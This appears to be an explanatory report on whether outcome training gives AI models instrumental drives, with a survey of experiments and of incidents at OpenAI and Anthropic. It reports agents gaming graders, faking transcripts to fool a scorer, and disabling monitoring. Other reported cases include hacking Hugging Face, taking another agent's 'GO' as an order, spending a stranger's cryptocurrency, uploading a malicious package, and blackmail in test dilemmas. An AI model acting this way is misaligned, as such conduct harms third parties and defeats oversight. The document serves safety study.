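The pressure to use more outcome training matters for safety mainly because this training may give models instrumental drives as well as making them better at their tasks. Researchers have tested this by comparing models before and after outcome training, and by training models in environments where they can cheat. Outcome training seems to make reward hacking more common. There is much less evidence that it makes models seek resources or influence, and models can pick up similar tendencies by imitation.

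### Success and wanting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to want things. By this they mean that it keeps steering toward an outcome and finds ways around obstacles, not that it has feelings. That habit helps with nearly every hard task, so rewarding success on almost any of them should reinforce it. Such a system might then develop instrumental drives too.

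Whether outcome training produces instrumental drives depends on what the training tasks reward. GRPO reinforces a habit only if it appears in a larger share of successful attempts than of failed ones. Suppose a model succeeds in four of eight attempts to fix a bug. If it obtained extra access to a server in three of the successes and one of the failures, the difference in shares is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and training reinforces the habit. A copy of the model that survives after the tests have run can't change their result, so copying might be equally common in successes and failures. If the model copied itself to another machine in one success and one failure, the difference is zero, and training doesn't reinforce copying.

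Alparslan and colleagues similarly reply that getting a mathematics or coding answer right gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources, preserve itself or deceive anyone. They also mention the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's argument that agents with different goals may pursue different means. The reply is strongest for short tasks. On an assignment that lasts for weeks, like those Anthropic hopes to sell, an agent will fail if it runs out of money or stops running halfway through, so training on such assignments could reward it for avoiding both.

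An instrumental drive would lead a model to gather access, money or influence, or to keep itself running, across many unrelated tasks. Deleting a failing test is reward hacking, but it isn't an instrumental drive, because the model gains nothing it could use on the next task. Continuing to try after twenty failures is persistence, which is often what customers are paying for. Song and colleagues' coder, which worked longer on bugs after outcome training, may be an example of persistence.

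Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated both reward hacking and self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies did well on whether its results would hold in real use. The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results tend to attract more attention than null ones.

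### One model before and after

Some early work looked at models that differed in more than their training method. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examined whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals, and Bondarenko et al. (2025) studied models that cheated at chess. Models from different companies also differ in size, data and safety training, and any of these could explain a difference in behavior. Comparing a model with a later version of itself removes most of these differences.

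*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight situations where a model can score well by doing something its user wouldn't want. In one, the model is a sales assistant that can meet its quota on the last day of the quarter only by logging an invalid sale. In another, it is a programmer that must either pass a set of tests, one of which is wrong, or decline to submit anything. In a third, it is an email assistant that decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing it with a better assistant. For the email case, the researchers measured how much more often the model hid that message than a similar one about replacing the user's Slack assistant.

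They ran these tests on four open models before and after reinforcement learning: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, and two 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. The average rate roughly quadrupled on the coding tasks, where the models had done much of their training, and rose by 43 percent on the other tasks.

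The main confound is ability. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder situations to cheat at all, so part of the increase may reflect more capable models. Longer reasoning probably explains less of the increase. When the researchers told released models from several companies to reason more, gaming increased only slightly, and every model had at least one situation in which it decreased. The released models also differed a lot, with Grok 4 gaming the tests most often and two Claude models least, even though companies now use reinforcement learning on nearly all such models.

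OLMo had the smallest increase, 32 percent, but its "before" version was unusual because it had learned to reason by imitating R1 and QwQ-32B. Those models had learned from rewards, so the "before" version may already have picked up some of their behavior. OLMo's "after" version had also been trained on preferred and rejected answers.

Alparslan and colleagues tested the same stretch of this larger OLMo's training, using the 76 prompts from He and colleagues' benchmark that they had given the smaller model. The larger model produced worrying reasoning on 27 prompts before the two later stages and on 17 afterward. It stopped doing so on 17 of the original 27 and started on 7 others. The overall drop matches the one in the smaller model.

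So the same training made OLMo 32B about a third more likely to game a task and about a third less likely to write about instrumental goals. These results are consistent if outcome training rewards cheating but not self-preservation. The second result is weaker than it looks, though, because the researchers cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, and a reasoning model can use that many before it decides anything. If OLMo learned to think for longer, some of its answers after training may have been cut off before it wrote about instrumental goals.

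### Working for the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a habit more general than any one way of cheating. They call a model reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes the grader, the program that scores its work, will reward. Almost every training task has a grader, so a model that learns to predict what the grader will reward can do well on nearly all tasks.

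The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety-testing organization Apollo Research, had access to intermediate versions of a model from OpenAI's o3 reinforcement-learning run, which outsiders rarely see. The model had no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

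| Version of the model | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in the run and by about 68 late in the run. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, the late version was again much more sensitive to its belief about the grader than the early version.

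Better memory of the invented documents could also explain this pattern. To check, the researchers used similar documents that set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or European law on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader. If they were just learning the documents better, their behavior should have changed about as much when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, but it changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The study did not include a version trained only by imitation.

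The group also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat. When the models chose between two ways of writing a loop, the grader's supposed preference shifted the choices of the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by an average of 33 percentage points, and those of the cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points in the original to 15 in the cheating version.

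This is the best evidence so far that outcome training can teach a general strategy rather than a collection of tricks. The result still falls short of showing a drive to acquire resources or survive. A model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal. The experiment can't distinguish the two, and it doesn't show what such a model would do in a job where it believes nobody is grading it.

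### From cheating to framing a colleague

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models that learn to cheat also misbehave in other ways. Researchers told models about ways to cheat, either in a prompt or through invented documents, then trained them with reinforcement learning in Anthropic's real coding environments. Jose and Stastny (2026) summarize the results in *Shallow Beliefs*. Models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, sabotage safety research and misbehave in other ways unrelated to passing coding tests. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misbehavior didn't follow.

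Outsiders can't inspect Claude or Anthropic's training environments, so a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on open models, two OLMo and two gpt-oss (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). For comparison, the team ran the same reinforcement learning in environments without the loopholes.

One of the tests comes close to measuring a drive for influence. The model works as a trading assistant at an investment firm and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading program if one more human manager breaks the securities rules. The model can frame a colleague by making up a violation. The table shows how often models that had learned to cheat framed a colleague.

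| Model | How it learned about the cheats | Framed the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Prompt | 18% |
| OLMo 32B | Prompt | 27% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Prompt | 4% |
| OLMo 7B, two runs | Invented documents | 65% and 39% |
| OLMo 32B, two runs | Invented documents | 25% and 15% |

The figures for models that learned from a prompt come from the runs with the most flagrant misbehavior, so a typical run would probably show less of it. Most models framed the colleague more often than their counterparts without loopholes, but gpt-oss-120b hardly changed. When the team combined the prompt and the documents, gpt-oss-120b became slightly less misaligned overall. One comparison is harder to interpret because the OLMo 7B model without loopholes had drifted a little toward misbehavior. The researchers concluded that the models cheated consistently, but that the cheating didn't always spread to other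 misbehavior.

Jose and Stastny, at Redwood Research, got a more consistent result with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints for getting past them, such as making the program exit before any test could run. They trained five copies under each condition. Their misalignment score combined the trading test with nine other measures. Copies that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The score didn't rise for copies that never learned to cheat, or for those trained in a version of the environment without the loopholes.

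A change in the instructions also prevented the spread. Jose and Stastny told some copies that their only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was fine in this case. These copies learned to cheat, but they scored about as low on misalignment as copies that never learned to. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats without permission learns to see itself as one that breaks rules, while a model with permission doesn't, because it is following them. Jose and Stastny mention that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they tested, so the method may not work for every model.

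The two researchers then tried to teach the same lesson in advance, using about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as helpful to developers. The model seemed to accept the idea and defended it in debates. After reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than the copies that had not been trained on the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55.

These experiments link influence-seeking to rewarded cheating more than to outcome training itself. The same method had little effect on Llama when the tests were sound. Developers can't be sure their tests are sound, which helps explain why the buyers Barber and Denain interviewed cared most about whether a model could fool the scoring program. The researchers also made cheating unusually easy to discover by describing the loopholes beforehand. The trading test gives the model a reason to frame someone, so it shows that a model will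 take an opportunity for more influence but doesn't test whether it will look for one.

### Which habits training strengthens

A reward can make one bad behavior more common and another rarer, as it may have done with OLMo. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tries to predict which will happen, using an idea from population genetics. A behavior, like a gene, spreads according to how common it is initially and how much advantage it brings.

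Suppose that a share $\pi$ of a model's attempts contain some behavior, and that those attempts earn $g$ standard deviations more reward than the other attempts at the same problem. Under GRPO, the log-odds of the behavior, $L = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, then change roughly in proportion to $g$. If the advantage stays constant, after $t$ training steps

$$L_t = L_0 + c\,g\,t$$

where $c$ depends on the training settings. If $cg$ is 0.1, a habit that starts in 20 percent of attempts reaches 50 percent after 14 steps, and one that starts in 1 percent needs 46. If the habit is a disadvantage of the same size, the more common one falls to 5 percent after 16 steps.

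The researchers measured both quantities after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Together, they predicted later behavior better than the starting rate alone, and also predicted whether a misbehavior would become more or less common under different rewards. This fits the idea that models learn habits through imitation, and rewards then strengthen some and weaken others. Skipping a broken test helps a model pass, so rewards can favor it. Thinking about how to avoid shutdown doesn't help a model solve an equation and may use up tokens it needs, so OLMo's training could plausibly have discouraged it.

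The forecast could miss the instrumental drives that most worry safety researchers. These drives might appear only on long tasks or in more capable models, and nobody can measure the advantage of a strategy that the model has never tried.

### Drives learned from text

Models can come to favor self-preservation without any outcome training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, changing only what the training text said about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options. The worse option would help with many possible goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The table shows how often the models chose it. Two of the models' training text included documents the researchers had written about situations similar to those in the first set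 of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the second set.

| Text about AI | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random between two options would choose the worse one half the time, so the 45 percent is weak evidence that ordinary text makes a model favor self-preservation. The extra documents about misbehaving AI did little more than raise the rate to chance. The large drop with good examples is much more convincing. It lasted through supervised fine-tuning and a round of training on preferred and rejected answers. After those stages, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates were 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary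 text and 9 percent for the one with good examples. However, choosing an option in a written question is very different from acting on it.

Larger commercial models raise the same question. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from several companies sometimes resist human oversight in scenarios designed to provoke it, at rates that vary widely by model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic investigated one such case, the blackmail that Claude 4 models sometimes attempted in fictional dilemmas. They considered whether Anthropic's own training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail and concluded that it mostly had not. They think that Claude's safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chat, hadn't covered situations in which Claude acts on its own, so it fell back on what pretraining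 had taught it about AIs, much of it from science fiction.

Part of their evidence is that the role affects the model's behavior. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Another part is that further imitation training reduced misbehavior. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's guiding principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In another, examples of an AI declining to misbehave lowered the average misbehavior rate in three dilemmas from 22 to 15 percent, while examples that also gave good reasons lowered it to about 3 percent.

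Reducing a behavior with new text doesn't prove that old text caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude's behavior kept improving during reinforcement learning, which is hard to explain if rewards were the source of the problem. But Anthropic's reinforcement learning includes training for harmlessness, which may have outweighed any bad effect of the rewards for coding or other tasks. Separating these effects would require a version of Claude whose reinforcement learning left out the harmlessness training.

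A more direct comparison favors outcome training. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared models that learned new tasks through supervised fine-tuning with models trained on automatically checked rewards. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' alignment more, especially their safety, factual accuracy and willingness to follow instructions about how to behave. Models trained on rewards became better at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training, but they also made up more facts. The study measured broad changes in behavior, and a model could still behave well in conversation while learning to cheat on its tasks.

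### What a student inherits

A company that avoids outcome training by copying another model may still copy some of that model's habits, even through text that seems unrelated to them. According to a later paper, researchers in the original experiment, *Subliminal Learning* (2025), told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. Student models trained on the numbers it produced sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

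In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether agents can inherit a more dangerous preference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it do 400 harmless tasks, such as listing folders. They discarded every log that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 patterns such as "remov" or "purg". This left 64 to 245 logs, depending on the run, for the student model to imitate.

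The student then faced problems that it could solve either destructively or reversibly, such as what to do about a suspicious file. Its first action was destructive 35.5 percent of the time, up from 1.2 percent before training. The rate varied widely across three training runs, from 8.8 to 59.8 percent. When the agents could investigate and their actions took effect, the student permanently destroyed something in 33.9 percent of its attempts, compared with 6.4 percent for the original model.

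Distillation itself caused some of the change in the simpler test. Students of a teacher that favored reversible actions also became somewhat more destructive. When the agents could investigate first, that effect disappeared, but the effect of the teacher that favored deletion remained. A student from a different model family acquired some of the preference for deletion, as did larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

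The result may depend on the researchers' use of LoRA to train the student. LoRA saves compute by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that this method caused the original subliminal effect. If that also holds for agents, a developer that retrains the whole model might face less risk from well-filtered logs.

Commercial distillation usually doesn't hide the teacher's behavior so carefully, and ordinary imitation can also pass on the teacher's judgment. *Imprinting* (2026) trained students on teachers that differed in how readily they accepted harm to people. In a new management scenario, the student of the harm-accepting teacher risked human safety, while the student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option.

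The teacher's bad habit didn't emerge from rewards for useful work in either study. Dang and colleagues implanted theirs on purpose, and a preference for deleting things isn't an instrumental drive. For a full test, researchers would have to find such a drive in a teacher after ordinary outcome training and then look for it in students. The studies do suggest that a company can't assume a copied model is safe just because its own training contained no rewards. The company may also have to choose its remedy carefully, since in *Imprinting*, supervised safety fine-tuning after distillation made the students less likely to avoid harm, while training on preferred and rejected answers made them more likely to.

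## Incident reports: what agents did in testing and use

In most experiments on reward hacking, researchers set up a loophole and count how often a model uses it. Incident reports describe agents that had real tools, and sometimes days to work, and found loopholes nobody had planned. These reports are good evidence of how far an agent will go but weaker evidence of why, because nobody ran the same agent with different training.

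### Composer 2.5 and the leftover files

According to Cursor, an agent created some of Composer 2.5's training tasks by deleting a feature from a working program. Composer then had to write the feature again, and the program's tests scored the result. But some deletions left traces. Cursor found that Composer had once used a leftover cache file to recover the outline of a deleted function. Another time, it had reconstructed part of an outside library from compiled code.

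Cursor attributes this to outcome training. It wrote that creating practice tasks at scale can cause unexpected reward hacking, and that Composer's workarounds grew more sophisticated as the model became more capable. This is plausible, but Cursor gave no rates and no comparison with Kimi K2.5, the model it started from. Training may have taught Composer to look for leftover traces of the missing code, or only made it skilled enough to use them. In an ordinary job, recovering a lost function this way would be good work. It was cheating here only because Cursor wanted the model to practice writing the feature, and the recovered code passed the same tests.

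This isn't an instrumental drive, and neither is deleting a failing test. But a habit of searching the surroundings for anything useful would help with many tasks, and a similar habit did much more damage at OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to see the models' full ability.

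Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product.

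OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 percent were on the message board. But most of the agents using the board at the time of the attack joined in, including over 90 percent of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before it began. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, although some refused.

METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, while Hugging Face's investigators concluded that they wanted to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Most of their joint projects before the attack were attempts to get around this check. At least 20 percent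 of the agents showed interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7 percent managed to fake small parts of them. In every case METR saw, the stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people.

This evidence comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that influenced them. It was also far too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR found that this model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about.

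OpenAI's scorer never made the check. Any agent could have submitted its flag on the first day and passed, so the attack gained the agents nothing. This looks a lot like the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in the laboratory, since the agents' belief about the scorer shaped their actions, even though it was false.

Some of the behavior is harder to explain by rewards. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts, to collect information for the others. Outcome training normally rewards an attempt for its own result, so it should discourage such volunteering. Some volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves and had little to lose. OpenAI also trains its models to work in teams, and it believes the unapproved communication came from that training.

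The break-in is also the closest thing in these reports to an instrumental drive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information for the group. Agents had also sought access on unrelated tasks. In May, during training, one agent tried to reach the internet because it couldn't open the files it needed for a spreadsheet. In each case, though, the access would have helped the agents pass a test, and nobody has shown that they would seek it when it wouldn't help.

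### What OpenAI thinks caused it

METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI searched records of earlier training runs to find out. Over the runs that led to the research model, agents increasingly cheated and probed systems outside the task. Unapproved messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got around this restriction, copied the original and earned a high reward. OpenAI states that the reward reinforced this behavior and that such reinforcement may have contributed to what happened in July.

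This is unusually direct, since the developer says its own rewards strengthened the habit. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the software developer Simon Willison had also suspected reinforcement learning. But some of the increase may only reflect a more capable model, as in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' comparisons.

OpenAI also blames persistence on tasks that nobody could solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were from this group. For any one task, that makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

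$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Agents allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI calls persistence valuable, and it is for customers with long jobs. But a company can't easily train an agent to work on a hard problem for days without also making it persist on impossible ones.

The original instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness, so they were not the cause. But agents often treated messages from other agents as instructions. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Instructions could also have prevented much of the harm. In later tests, using ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The setting largely determined whether the model acted on any habits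 left by training.

### Other cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began publishing a list of incidents after the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, a model that OpenAI described as "highly persistent" got past a government website's controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of its answers correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the problem. In another, a GPT-5.6 Sol model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after concluding that the money was "effectively abandoned". The first case suggests both over-persistence and unreliable rewards, and the second suggests that the model rationalized away a doubt about whether it had permission.

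OpenAI disclosed that some agents in ordinary internal use had disabled its monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). ABC News reported in October that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. OpenAI suggested this might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

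Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behavior. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded a limit in its browsing tool. Usually it worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which is consistent with over-persistence. Anthropic judged the impact outside the company to be minimal.

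A month earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of four more serious incidents. A faulty setup had left Claude connected to the internet during hacking exercises, although it had been told it had no access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model had also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed.

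Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

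Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples of it appeared during reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common as training went on. That differs from OpenAI's result, but OpenAI measured probing, which is closer to what Anthropic calls recklessness than to biased reasoning.

Anthropic also recreated the problem in a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks that new training environments, including some for reinforcement learning, reduced biased reasoning. If so, the behavior that reinforcement learning rewards may matter more than how much of it a model gets.

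### Why the cause remains uncertain

To isolate the effect of outcome training, researchers would need an agent that was as capable as OpenAI's research model but had learned only by imitation. They could give it the same impossible tasks and the same number of days to work on them, and see whether it broke out. No such agent exists. SERA, the coding agent trained by imitation, is far weaker, and its teacher had very likely learned from rewards. A strong imitator might well misbehave too, because people have written plenty about stolen passwords, and any agent that can't solve its task has to stop, fail or try something else.

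A more practical approach would be to trace a behavior to particular training runs, as METR has urged, according to The Decoder. Researchers could then remove the rewarded cheating, retrain and compare the two models. OpenAI has deactivated its research model and restricted access to it, so even METR couldn't run new tests. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents.

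The published cases are also a poor sample. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki until Reuters wrote about it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quoted OpenAI as explaining that the case resembled ones it had already shared. Fortune (2026) then reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. According to California's complaint against the company, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had published only 27.

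Incident counts can't show which company's agents are safer. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took 21 cases from Anthropic's public documents and 3 from OpenAI's, probably because Anthropic had published more. A developer that trained only by imitation and published nothing would have no cases in such a count, however its agents behaved.

### What incidents cost developers

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, and the company wrote of "significant cost and delays". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also postponed its Astra model. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI blocked live internet access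 during training and evaluation.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered and misled the public. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. California is seeking a court order, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

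The penalties depend on what counts as a violation. The table compares two possible penalties with the cost of a delay and with the liability that would have changed a firm's decision in the two-firm game. It uses Anthropic's revenue for scale because OpenAI's is less well documented.

| Cost | Rough size |
|---|---|
| Penalties if each of 80 incidents is one violation | $400,000 |
| Penalties if each of a million misled users is one violation | $5 billion |
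| Falling a month behind on growth like Anthropic's in October | $0.8 billion for each month behind |
| Liability needed to make outcome training unprofitable in the game | $16 billion a year |

The first amount is less than three minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The last is a fifth of its yearly revenue, matching the game, where a firm that earned 50 gave up outcome training once its expected liability passed 10. The game's numbers are only illustrative, but the known costs would have to be much larger to make a real firm do the same. A court order to surrender profits could be large enough, but no court has ruled yet.

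Customers don't seem to have punished OpenAI either. Astra came out soon enough for Mowshowitz to credit it with helping OpenAI gain ground on Anthropic in the third quarter, when the break-in happened. Customers had little direct reason to leave, since the incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products. Much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, where agents ran code on 41 production servers.

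These costs also give developers more reason to contain their agents than to stop training them on outcomes. California's complaint covers safeguards, monitoring and public statements, all of which OpenAI could improve without changing how it trains its models. OpenAI has chosen to change its rewards as well. It plans to add safety examples to pretraining, but much of its plan is more reinforcement learning, with graders that check how an agent did a task and reward it for stopping when the task is broken.

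## Designs and rules intended to weaken the incentive

A measure weakens the incentive for outcome training if it makes that training more expensive than the alternatives, or if it makes the alternatives better. In the two-firm game, a firm that trains on outcomes gains

$$G = \Delta - c - \ell$$

whatever its rival does. Here $\Delta$ is the share of the market that the training moves, $c$ is what the training costs, and $\ell$ is the extra amount the firm expects to pay for harm because it trained this way. In the original game, $G$ is 20 − 10 − 0 = 10. A fee or delay that falls equally on every developer drops out of the formula. It may buy time for safety work, but outcome training pays as well as before.

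### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio wants to improve the alternatives to training on outcomes. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, which LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded that June, is trying to build. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he once showed a group of reinforcement-learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil," but he also distrusts ordinary imitation of people.

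LawZero would use roughly the same text as other developers but label it differently. If a company's memo says that its new drug is safe, the training data would record that the company wrote this, not that the drug is safe. Only things like measurements, proofs and program outputs would appear as plain facts. The model would then have to explain why the company wrote the memo, always considering the drug's safety as one possible explanation.

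Suppose that half of all new drugs are safe, and that companies call a drug safe 95 percent of the time when it is and 80 percent of the time when it isn't. The memo then says little about the drug:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{memo}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.54$$

An ordinary imitator that continues the company's memo will nearly always call the drug safe. Scientist AI should answer 54 percent.

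*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind Scientist AI. Its main requirement is "consequence invariance", which means that developers never use the effects of a released prediction to adjust the model or to choose between versions of it. For example, voters might trust an AI so much that they elect whichever candidate it names. If its developer rewarded it for forecasts that came true, it could learn to choose the winner instead of predicting who would win. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of past data, so training would never reward it for steering an election. The requirement rules out the kind of outcome training that produced today's agents.

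Separate software would decide whether to release an answer. It asks the same model how likely some harm $H$ is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't, and withholds the answer when

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha$$

where $Q$ is the model's probability, $\operatorname{logit} p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\alpha$ is a threshold that people choose. If an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 to 2 percent, the left side is 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. An answer that raises the chance from 1 to 1.1 percent scores only 0.10 and gets through. Ten answers like that could together raise the chance to about 2.6 percent, and Bengio and colleagues leave this problem of accumulating risk to whoever builds a real system.

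Their central result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous model, meaning one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

To define $R$, the researchers group untrained models by how well the models happen to fit the data, and take the highest share of dangerous models in any group. $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance that the trained model is dangerous would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number in practice, but the researchers argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is modest because training never rewards those errors.

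The researchers give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users over 100 risky messages each, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 percent chance, the chance of making all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. The researchers say that their theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because one network judges all the messages, so a single blind spot, such as one about emotional dependence, could cause most of the errors at once. Training on questions about safety should make such blind spots rarer, but only experiments can show by how much.

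### What LawZero has built

LawZero had published no results from a working Scientist AI by late November 2026. The one experimental paper on its research page tested whether existing open models can detect disturbances to their internal activity. The July theory paper lists what the relabeling step must achieve but gives no finished method for it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This conclusion comes from the theory, and nobody has tested it against an ordinary model of the same size.

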